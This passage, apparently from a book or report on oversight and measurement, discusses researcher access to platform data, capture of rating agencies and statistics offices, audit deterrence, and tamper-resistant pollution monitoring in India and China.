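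The order of publication may also have mattered. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first. They had expected these to show the smallest effects, but they were also the quickest to analyse. The first headlines were about Facebook's lack of influence. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, issued a statement about the results that, in Wagner's view, went beyond what the papers showed.

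Meta maintains that the outside researchers had full independence throughout. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Wagner and several of the researchers said Meta had provided virtually all the data they asked for and had not tried to influence the research. This is compatible with Wagner's criticism because the criticism concerns what Meta could have refused. A company that expected worse results might have refused more requests or not agreed to the project at all.

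The academics also used Meta's definitions. An internal Facebook classifier estimated each user's political leaning, and a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it posting falsehoods at least twice. By that standard, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu objects that this figure leaves out everything the fact-checkers missed. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about Covid vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught. If something similar held for political content, exposure to misinformation would be far more common than the figure suggests.

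### A feed that changed during the experiment

Even a platform that supplies complete data can change the system while researchers are studying it. The experiment with chronological feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. At the start of November, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group used the ordinary feed, so its feed changed partway through the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the published paper did not report this.

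In a separate dataset from Meta, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021. This affects how to interpret a finding by Guess and colleagues, who had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Readers could take that finding to mean that Facebook's usual algorithm filters out misinformation.

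For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. The emergency changes covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut the algorithmic figure by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 68, making the gap 32% instead of 41%. The two studies define untrustworthy content differently, so this estimate is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the ordinary algorithm still filtered out some misinformation.

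Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the replies. The study's researchers agreed that readers should not apply the results to algorithms in use at other times, but said their conclusions stood and they had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Wagner said Facebook had announced them publicly, but the researchers had not discussed them much.

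Meta had an obvious reason to make the changes in the weeks after a disputed election, and there is no evidence that it made them to influence the study. But Bagchi and colleagues are right that a company which knows it is being studied could make similar changes to improve its image. Platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register their plans in advance.

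A change during a study does little harm if researchers know its date, because they can analyse the periods before and after it separately. It may even help, since a change for all users can reveal effects that an experiment on a few thousand people would miss. But the public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

### A legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act replaces some of this permission with a legal duty. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, which are subject to the Act's strictest rules. Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and like counts. For non-public data, such as records of what users saw, they apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator of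 the country where the platform is established decides, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference talk by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, on what applicants for non-public data have to show. They must belong to an academic institution, inside or outside the EU, and have no commercial interest in the work. The research must concern a systemic risk, such as a threat to elections, fundamental rights or the protection of children. Applicants also have to show that they can't get the data elsewhere and will store them securely. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. The platform can ask the coordinator to amend a request that would create a serious security risk or expose trade secrets, but it must suggest another way to provide suitable data.

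The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. According to Weller, the coordinators had approved none by mid-September 2026, and some had gone back and forth with researchers several times. Researchers also have to guess what data a platform holds before they can request them, as the academics working with Meta did. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described these as superficial so far.

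Enforcement has moved faster on public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for obstructing researchers' access to public data, using misleading blue verification marks and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements. X is challenging the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reports that on 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the rules on transparency and researcher access, and gave the company six months to carry it out.

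In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Such a finding can lead to a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but the company can avoid this by agreeing to binding changes (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, so OpenAI now has to give researchers access to data too.

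### Reports and figures for regulators

The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and publish the results, so each platform can choose which part of a problem to emphasise. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) gives the example of X, which is under investigation over the risk that its chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent. In its report, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images people had made with other tools.

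TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Without the total, a reader can't tell whether a higher count the following year would mean that there were more such videos or that TikTok had got better at finding them.

A regulator can ask for specific figures instead. In February 2026 Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide data on how many posts they had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the order in court. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called the order the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator, and that Meta said the order had no clearly defined purpose. Ofcom replied that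 it needed the data to judge whether the new law was working, and that it had already narrowed its request.

On 30 October 2026 the High Court rejected the companies' argument that Ofcom's demands were disproportionate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of global turnover for the most serious breaches, which gives them a strong reason to answer. But the companies still do the counting, so a harmful post that their systems miss may never appear in the figures.

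### Methods that need no permission

Researchers can also collect data without the platform's cooperation. One method is scraping, in which software copies publicly visible pages. Scraping can't record who saw a post, and Boutopoulou notes that researchers in Britain need clearer legal protection to do it. Another method is data donation, in which users give researchers their own records. These records show what real users saw, but they cover only people who volunteer, and researchers usually receive them some time after the posts were seen.

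Researchers can also create test accounts and record what the platform shows them. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, a 2021 study of Twitter, ran automated accounts that differed in the first account they followed. Among those that started with the right-wing news site Breitbart, almost 15% of the links later shown in their feeds led to low-credibility sources, more than in any other group. But each group had only three accounts, and automated accounts may not behave like people. By contrast, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* describes a study that used proprietary Twitter data and had nearly two million users in its control group alone.

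Browser extensions come closest to replacing the platform in an experiment. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which Science published in 2025 under a different title, tested one on 1,256 users of X. When a participant opened X, the extension sent the feed to the researchers' server, where a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The server returned the feed in a new order about three seconds later.

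After a week of this, participants who saw far fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The effects were small but in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts caused them. Piccardi and colleagues did not test how long the effects lasted.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) used the same technique to test five new ranking algorithms with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. These included the kind of redesign that Meta had not allowed in 2020. On average, the new algorithms reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, but they also slightly worsened people's experiences on the platforms.

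This does not contradict the 2020 studies. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the effect Stray and colleagues found was less than a quarter of that size.

An independent experiment on X suggests another reason for caution about the 2020 results. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that researchers surveyed 4,965 active users in 2023. The algorithmic feed shifted some political views, and the shift persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. Stray and colleagues note, however, that hostility between the parties did not change. If Facebook's algorithm had a similar lasting effect, turning it off for three months in 2020 would not have revealed it.

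Browser extensions have serious limits as well. They can't change the feed in a phone app, and most people use social media on their phones. One survey firm sent Piccardi and colleagues 4,293 people, but only 1,753 managed to install the extension and open X, mainly because the others had unsupported devices or browsers. The researchers also couldn't see which posts X had passed over, so to add hostile posts to a feed, they had to take them from other participants' feeds. A platform can also try to stop such a study, as Facebook did with the Ad Observatory.

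### Privacy and security

Platforms have good reasons to refuse some requests. In the mid-2010s an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken it. The data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and Facebook later paid a $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' privacy. Even a careful study can involve people who never agreed to take part. The extension that Stray and colleagues used recorded 196 million posts and comments from participants' feeds, most of which other people must have written.

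Security is a concern too. If a platform explained exactly how it detects fake accounts, the people who run them could use the explanation to avoid detection.

These arguments are strongest for data about individuals and weakest for totals, such as the number of users who saw harmful posts. Bruns also reports Weller's point that platforms regularly sell the same data they call too sensitive for researchers. But the concerns are partly genuine, so an overseer can't treat every refusal to share data as a sign that a platform has something to hide.

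One solution is to let an independent body hold the data and decide which researchers may use them, under strict security rules. The British taskforce report led by Boutopoulou recommends such an intermediary alongside scraping and data donation. A 2025 law lets the government create a system of access for online safety research, but the government still has to decide how to fund and govern an intermediary. The intermediary would also need the power to check the data against the platform's own systems. Otherwise, it could unknowingly pass on a dataset as incomplete as the one Facebook gave Social Science One.

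## Capture of those who measure

An outside measurer helps an overseer only if the party it measures can't influence it. Indicator capture is influence by the regulated party, or another interested party, over the people or bodies that produce an indicator. Unlike gaming or falsification, capture doesn't require a firm to change its own behaviour or alter the record. If the managers at Berkshire Power had found a tester willing to overlook high emissions, their staff would not have needed to adjust the instruments before the annual test.

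A regulated party can influence those who measure it by paying them, or through the power to appoint and dismiss them. Measurers may also depend on the regulated party for expertise or access, as outside evaluators of AI models often depend on the developer. In other cases, the regulated party controls the definitions. In 1982 Britain changed its unemployment count from everyone registered for work to only those claiming benefits, which lowered the published total without moving anyone into a job. A regulated party can also send measurers more material than they have time to check.

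### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for ratings by subscription, but subscribers could easily pass them on to others. Since the early 1970s, the large agencies have mainly charged the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bond.

An issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary rating and then buy only the most favourable one. This practice, called rating shopping, inflates ratings even if every agency is honest, just as publishing the best of several scores did on the AI leaderboard. If three agencies make random errors with a standard deviation of one notch, the smallest step on the rating scale, the highest rating is on average 0.85 notches too high. Complex bonds leave more room for shopping because they are harder to rate accurately. Shopping becomes capture when an agency relaxes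 its standards to avoid losing customers.

Before 2008, agencies earned large fees for rating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pay out from a pool of loans or bonds, many of them backed by mortgages. InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* describes a study of 30 years of Moody's data, which found that ratings were more inflated for the kinds of debt that brought agencies the most revenue. Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) reports that within five years, Moody's had downgraded 27% of A-rated corporate bonds, 6% of municipal bonds and 3% of government bonds, but 53% of CDOs. Moody's objected that the study relied too heavily on the financial crisis. That objection is reasonable for the CDO figure, and these borrowers also differ in ways other than the fees they pay.

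Comparing different agencies' ratings of the same bonds avoids this problem. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. These were ordinary corporate bonds, although agencies have argued that inaccurate ratings were confined to complex securitised products, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes.

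More recent comparisons are less clear. They mostly use Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors. A page on its website, *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, quotes a study which concluded that charging issuers had inflated S&P's corporate ratings. But *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of charging produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

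Investors also have a stake in ratings, since bondholders would rather not see their bonds downgraded. Egan-Jones told the US securities regulator that it was unaware of what its clients had invested in, and the regulator penalised it because this was untrue.

Even so, a second rating agency with different customers can improve the first one's work. CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014) summarises research that found S&P's ratings responded more to changes in risk after Egan-Jones began rating the same companies.

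The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends issuer-paid ratings on the grounds that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs defaulted less often than lower-rated ones, even in the crisis. This shows that agencies ranked these securities roughly correctly, but they could still have inflated the ratings. If an agency rated every CDO three notches too high, the order would be right, but an investor who treated an A-rated CDO as equally safe as an A-rated corporate bond would underestimate its risk.

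### Argentina's price index

Governments can capture an indicator by deciding who runs the office that produces it. In January 2007, after annual inflation rose above 12%, Argentina's government took direct control of the national statistics office, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. By mid-2007 the official inflation rate was 8.6%, while private estimates ranged from 15% to 20%, according to MercoPress' *Official unconvincing Argentine July inflation* (2007). The government replied that the private samples were small and unrepresentative.

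Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, answered this objection with a much larger sample. From October 2007 to March 2011, software recorded the price of every product on the websites of large supermarkets in Argentina and four other Latin American countries. Cavallo combined these prices into indexes, using official weights where possible, and compared them with official figures for the same kinds of goods. In Chile the online index rose by 3.0% a year and the official one by 3.2%. In Venezuela, where inflation was high, the figures were 27.4% and 29.4%. Only in Argentina did the two differ greatly, and the error spread to every statistic that depended on prices:

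| Argentine statistic | Official figure | Figure using online prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual inflation, 2007–2011 | 8.4% | 20.1% |
| People in extreme poverty, early 2011 | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| People in poverty, early 2011 | 9.9% | 25.9% |
| Annual economic growth, March 2011 | 10% | 0.5% |

The growth figure is only a rough approximation, because supermarkets sell a small part of what an economy produces. The evidence for the inflation gap is much stronger, because the gap remained when Cavallo used a second supermarket, only goods under government price controls, or a basket of 45 basic foods.

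Official inflation rose and fell at the same times as online inflation, and Cavallo could closely reproduce the official index by taking a third of the online rate. This suggests that INDEC's price collectors did their work properly and that somebody reduced the total at the end, when only a handful of people saw it. Control over appointments had made falsification easy, and an audit of the price collectors would probably have missed it.

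The government also put pressure on other sources. In February 2011 several economists received letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail if they kept publishing their own estimates, and most eventually stopped. Seven provinces announced that they would no longer publish theirs. They relied on federal tax money, so an overseer would have been wrong to count each one as an independent source. The supermarket data were independent because Cavallo collected them remotely. INDEC stopped producing the discredited index in December 2015, and *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* (Cavallo and Bertolotto, 2016) uses online prices to fill the gap from 2007 onward.

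### The dismissal of the top US labour statistician

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. President Donald Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, and wrote that the figures were "RIGGED". Revisions are routine, because many employers answer the bureau's survey late. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this one was the 28th largest of 482 since 1985, and that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation.

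The White House said that Trump would restore trust in the bureau. NOTUS's *'You Will Mislead People'* reports that a Labor Department official complained that the commissioner had let problems develop without telling the department. The department's internal watchdog later began investigating how the bureau collects and reports its data (Jones, 2025).

*Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) describes what followed. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A career official ran the bureau for a year, until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined it in 2015. Hours before the vote, the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. It had also reported job losses in several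 months.

The dismissal was clearly pressure on those who measure, but there is no evidence that anyone has falsified the figures since. A bureau that wanted to please the president would hardly have published such numbers. Subtler effects are still possible, such as staff avoiding a change of method that would produce bad news.

The bureau has also lost capacity, which can make figures less accurate without biasing them in anyone's favour. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It has cut the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A government shutdown left it with no unemployment rate for October 2025. Its underfunding had begun years earlier, under both parties.

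Matsumoto says he is the bureau's only political appointee and that career staff will approve any change of method. If so, falsifying the figures would be harder than it seems to have been in Argentina, because it would need the help of many people whom the president cannot easily fire. But the administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, and Erica Groshen, a former head of the bureau, fears they will include statisticians.

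Bloom and colleagues, who include Groshen, estimated what the loss of trust cost. They used an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertain economic policy, which rose from an average of 251 in the week before the dismissal to 378 in the week after. Attributing about a fifth of the rise to the dismissal, after adjusting for the job revisions, gave an estimated output loss of $19 billion, while attributing 70% gave $73 billion. Both estimates are fragile because the dismissal was front-page news, so the index may have risen partly because newspapers wrote about it, whether or not businesses became more cautious.

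### Reported growth and night lights

To find out how common such overstatement is, researchers need a measure of economic activity that no statistics office controls. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses satellite measurements of night-time light, which usually increases as an economy grows. The paper examines the elasticity of reported GDP to light, which is the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light increases by 1%. If all governments reported honestly, this elasticity should not depend on how democratic they are, other things being equal.

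Martinez compared 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, using Freedom House's political freedom ratings, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* For the same growth in light, autocracies reported higher GDP growth than democracies. The results suggest that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. These errors accumulate, so if an economy grew by 4% a year and its government reported 5.4%, the reported economy would be 31% too large after 20 years.

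The gap was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate. In a *Q&A* with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez adds that the overstatement was concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Autocracies did not inflate their trade figures, which outsiders can check. Differences in how countries use electric light would not easily explain that pattern.

Night lights are nevertheless a crude measure. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) found that the elasticity varies with the period, the satellite, the size of the areas compared and whether they are urban. Satellites record light at about 1:30 or 3 in the morning, after most evening activity has ended, and changes in their readings mainly reflect newly lit land. In the United States, light has been decreasing while the economy grows. The paper also re-examined the 2012 study that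 made the method popular among economists. Lights had seemed to explain 77% of the variation in countries' GDP over time, but the figure fell to 21% without the contribution of changes common to all countries.

Autocracies might therefore have a higher elasticity for reasons other than manipulation, such as faster-growing cities. Martinez tested differences in urbanisation, electrification and economic structure, and they did not explain the result. But letting the relationship between light and GDP vary by country gives markedly lower estimates of manipulation, and an early draft of Martinez's paper put the overstatement at only 15–30%. Some errors are also unintentional. *Why Is Growth in Developing Countries So Hard to Measure?* (Angrist, Goldberg and Jolliffe, 2021) points to outdated methods and large informal economies in poorer countries.

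The evidence that autocracies overstate growth on average is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 35%. An average also reveals little about any one country. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night lights to set the weights on other Chinese indicators, and their results were consistent with faster growth than China had reported. Satellites also cannot show who altered a figure. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024), which also relies on night lights, found more manipulation in decentralised countries, so some of it may happen in local offices before the data reach the national office.

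### Too much information

In control theory, an extra measurement never makes a system less observable, because the observer can process any number of readings. Regulators, however, have limited staff, and the legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that companies can gain control over a regulator's decisions by giving it too much information, even if all of it is true.

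Her argument concerns how American agencies make rules. An agency publishes a proposal, and anyone may comment. Courts can overturn the rule if the agency ignored a significant objection, but they often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised with the agency first. Companies therefore have good reason to raise every objection they can think of, in as much technical detail as possible. They face no penalty for submitting too much, and the agency has to read it all.

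Suppose an agency has 2,000 staff hours for a rule, and 50 companies each raise 20 different technical objections that take four hours each to answer. Answering them all would take 4,000 hours. The agency can delay the rule or save time by granting exemptions to the companies whose objections are hardest to answer. Environmental and consumer groups also have to read the material to reply to it. Many lack the resources to do so, so the agency hears mainly from the companies it regulates.

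Wagner and two colleagues later studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Industry supplied the great majority of the comments, and public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules. This fits her argument but does not prove it, because there are other possible explanations. Companies know their own factories best and may have had more to say, and the groups may have saved their efforts for the rules that mattered most to them.

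### Telling expertise from capture

Closeness to industry can also improve measurement. A company may show a rating agency confidential plans that it would withhold from outsiders, which might help explain why S&P was more accurate than Egan-Jones. A regulator who has worked in a chemical plant will know where a leak is likely to be. Rules that exclude everyone with ties to an industry may leave an overseer with independent but less accurate measurers.

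A rater close to the industry can be both more biased and more accurate than a distant one. Suppose the distant rater's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 notches, while the close rater is on average 1 notch too generous, with a standard deviation of 1. The average squared error is 4 for the distant rater and 1² + 1² = 2 for the close one, so the captured rater is more accurate. An overseer who knew the average bias could subtract it and reduce the average squared error to 1. But if the rater is more generous to clients who pay more, a single correction will not remove the bias for each client.

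An overseer should look at the direction of the errors as well as their size. Expertise should reduce errors in both directions, whereas capture skews them in the regulated party's favor. Checking the direction requires later outcomes, such as defaults, or a measurement from an independent source.

Capture should also produce larger errors where more is at stake. German banks underestimated risk only on the loans where a low estimate saved them capital, and S&P's ratings rose after 1974 only where the conflict of interest was strong. Errors caused by lack of skill would not match financial incentives so closely. The best evidence comes from changing who pays or appoints the measurer while everything else stays the same, as in an experiment on the pay of environmental auditors in India. If the readings change while the measurer's expertise does not, the old arrangement was influencing the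 readings.

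## Audits and measurements the regulated party does not control

An overseer can keep firms honest by randomly auditing a small share of their reports, as long as a firm that cheats expects to lose more than it gains. This fails if the firm can predict the audits, influence the auditors or easily afford the penalty.

### How many audits deter cheating

Suppose a firm gains g by falsifying a report. The overseer audits a share p of all reports, an audit of a false report detects the falsification with probability d, and the firm then pays a penalty F. Cheating doesn't pay if

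p × d × F ≥ g

If the gain is $100,000 and the penalty is $1 million, the overseer has to audit 10% of reports when audits always detect falsification, and 20% when they detect it half the time. Smaller penalties require many more audits:

| Penalty | Audits needed if they always detect | Audits needed if they detect half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 10% | 20% |
| $200,000 | 50% | 100% |
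| $150,000 | 67% | Impossible |
| $80,000 | Impossible | Impossible |

When the law caps the penalty below what a firm gains by cheating, or the firm has too little money to pay a larger one, cheating is profitable even if the overseer audits every report. The same is true when audits are unlikely to detect cheating. The annual test at the Berkshire power plant could not detect the false readings because staff reset the instruments beforehand, so more tests of that kind would not have helped.

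Better audits can also save money. If an overseer supervises 1,000 firms and each audit costs $5,000, auditing 10% of them costs $500,000 and auditing 20% costs $1 million. With a $1 million penalty, a firm that falsifies its data faces the same expected penalty of $100,000 whether the overseer audits 10% of firms and always detects falsification or audits 20% and detects it half the time. The more accurate audit is therefore worth up to twice as much.

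Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out which claims are worth auditing when audits are expensive. In his model, only the owner of a project knows how much it earned, unless someone pays for an audit. Among claims that never lead to an audit, the owner would always choose the one requiring the smallest payment to the investor, so the payment has to be the same for all of them. When audits cannot be random, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan, in which the owner either pays a fixed sum or declares a low return, submits to an audit and pays less.

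A regulator can focus its audits on reports that benefit the firm. Firms seldom have a reason to invent violations, so the regulator can usually accept an admission without an audit and check the reports that claim no violations instead.

Townsend then showed that auditing low claims at random can work better than auditing all of them. Suppose a project earns either $100,000 or $40,000, and the owner owes the investor $60,000 in the first case and $20,000 in the second. After a high return, an honest owner keeps $40,000, while one who claims a low return keeps $80,000 unless an audit exposes the lie, in which case the investor takes everything. Leaving aside the cost of the audit, an owner who cares only about the average outcome gains nothing by lying once the investor audits half of all low claims. Auditing the other half would cost money without deterring anyone else. Even fewer audits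 would deter owners who are afraid of ruin.

Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, and that both sides trust a random device to determine when one takes place. An overseer may find it hard to keep auditing at random. If the threat of an audit deters misreporting, auditors will find nothing, and a government looking for savings may cut the audits. Auditors may also be dishonest.

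### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. Dishonest auditors could lose their certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

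Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants used the new system and the other 240 continued as before. The new system made four changes:

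- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges that could not audit these plants themselves made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

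Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, at 75–100% of it:

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
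|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors in the old system even reported that some plants only just met the legal limit when their pollution was far below it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting narrow compliance was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low figure.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked in both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

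About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and limiting their influence on the average reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

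The reductions in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The deterrence condition helps to explain this. The regulator cut off a plant's utilities or threatened to close it in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits raised the chance of detection for every plant, but those slightly over the limit were still unlikely to be punished.

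The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. Without repeat readings, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing figures, and they would still have profited from a reputation for leniency if they had not been assigned at random.

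Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant, including some of the plants' spending on pollution control, and the benefit at about $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors.

### Automatic air monitors in China

Automatic reporting gives officials fewer chances to alter a reading before it reaches the overseer. Chinese cities used to collect their own air pollution data and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Cleaner air helped local officials win promotion, so they had a reason to leave out the worst hours or report lower figures. Under a new system, stations send their readings to the central government in real time, and software flags inconsistencies between neighbouring stations. The government ordered 74 cities to switch by January 2013,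 another 116 by January 2014 and the remaining 177 by November 2014.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) examines levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, at 654 stations in 123 cities. The stations kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10, so a sudden rise on the day of the switch would point to earlier underreporting.

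Immediately after automation, reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the post-automation average. Satellite measurements of particles showed no such jump, and neither did monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities. Reported levels also stayed higher over the following year.

The rise varied so much between cities that the 35% figure is a poor guide to any particular one. Greenstone and colleagues had enough data to study 74 cities separately, and found a statistically significant increase in 33 of them. The estimated increase was more than 75 micrograms in 12 cities. Underreporting was more common in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the average increase across the 74 cities as 28.2 micrograms, or roughly 30%. In the earlier working paper, giving more weight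 to cities with more precise estimates reduced the average to about 17 micrograms.

False readings had probably also misled residents, since online searches for anti-smog masks roughly tripled when the new system started. But the government was also publicising air pollution at the time, so the more accurate readings may not have caused the whole increase.

Local officials could still interfere with the air around the sensors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how officials sprayed water near monitoring stations, and how some in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations over to six private firms that it selected and paid.

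Cities could still reward the firms that ran their monitoring stations with other business, such as contracts to monitor pollution in industrial zones. Fisman and colleagues studied city-firm pairs that signed at least one such contract between 2015 and 2018. Before the reform, the chance of a contract in a given quarter was 12.5%. After it, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more if the firm also ran the city's stations. Once a city had signed a contract with the firm that ran its stations, reported pollution fell by 3–5%, while satellite estimates did not change. The increase in contracts occurred mainly in cities whose party secretary was still young enough to be promoted.

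This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the firms altering readings and the cities chose when to sign the contracts. But the satellite comparison makes it unlikely that cleaner air explains the readings. The evidence suggests that paying monitors from a central pool isn't enough if the party they monitor can reward them in another way. The central government could have banned the firms from doing other business with the cities they monitored, although Fisman and colleagues suspect that fewer firms would then have bid for the monitoring work.

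Operators may also turn a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They also tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. One remedy they assess is estimating missing readings from satellite data, which would make switching off a monitor less useful.

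### Satellites and methane

A city government can't tamper with a satellite. But most satellites measure particles in the whole column of air above a place, so they are better at detecting a pattern across many sites than at judging one factory.

Satellite data are also not always independent. Some of the most detailed pollution maps combine satellite images with readings from ground monitors, so a falsified ground reading can distort the map too. Fisman and colleagues rejected one dataset for this reason. An overseer who treated such a map and the monitors as independent sources would count the monitor readings twice.

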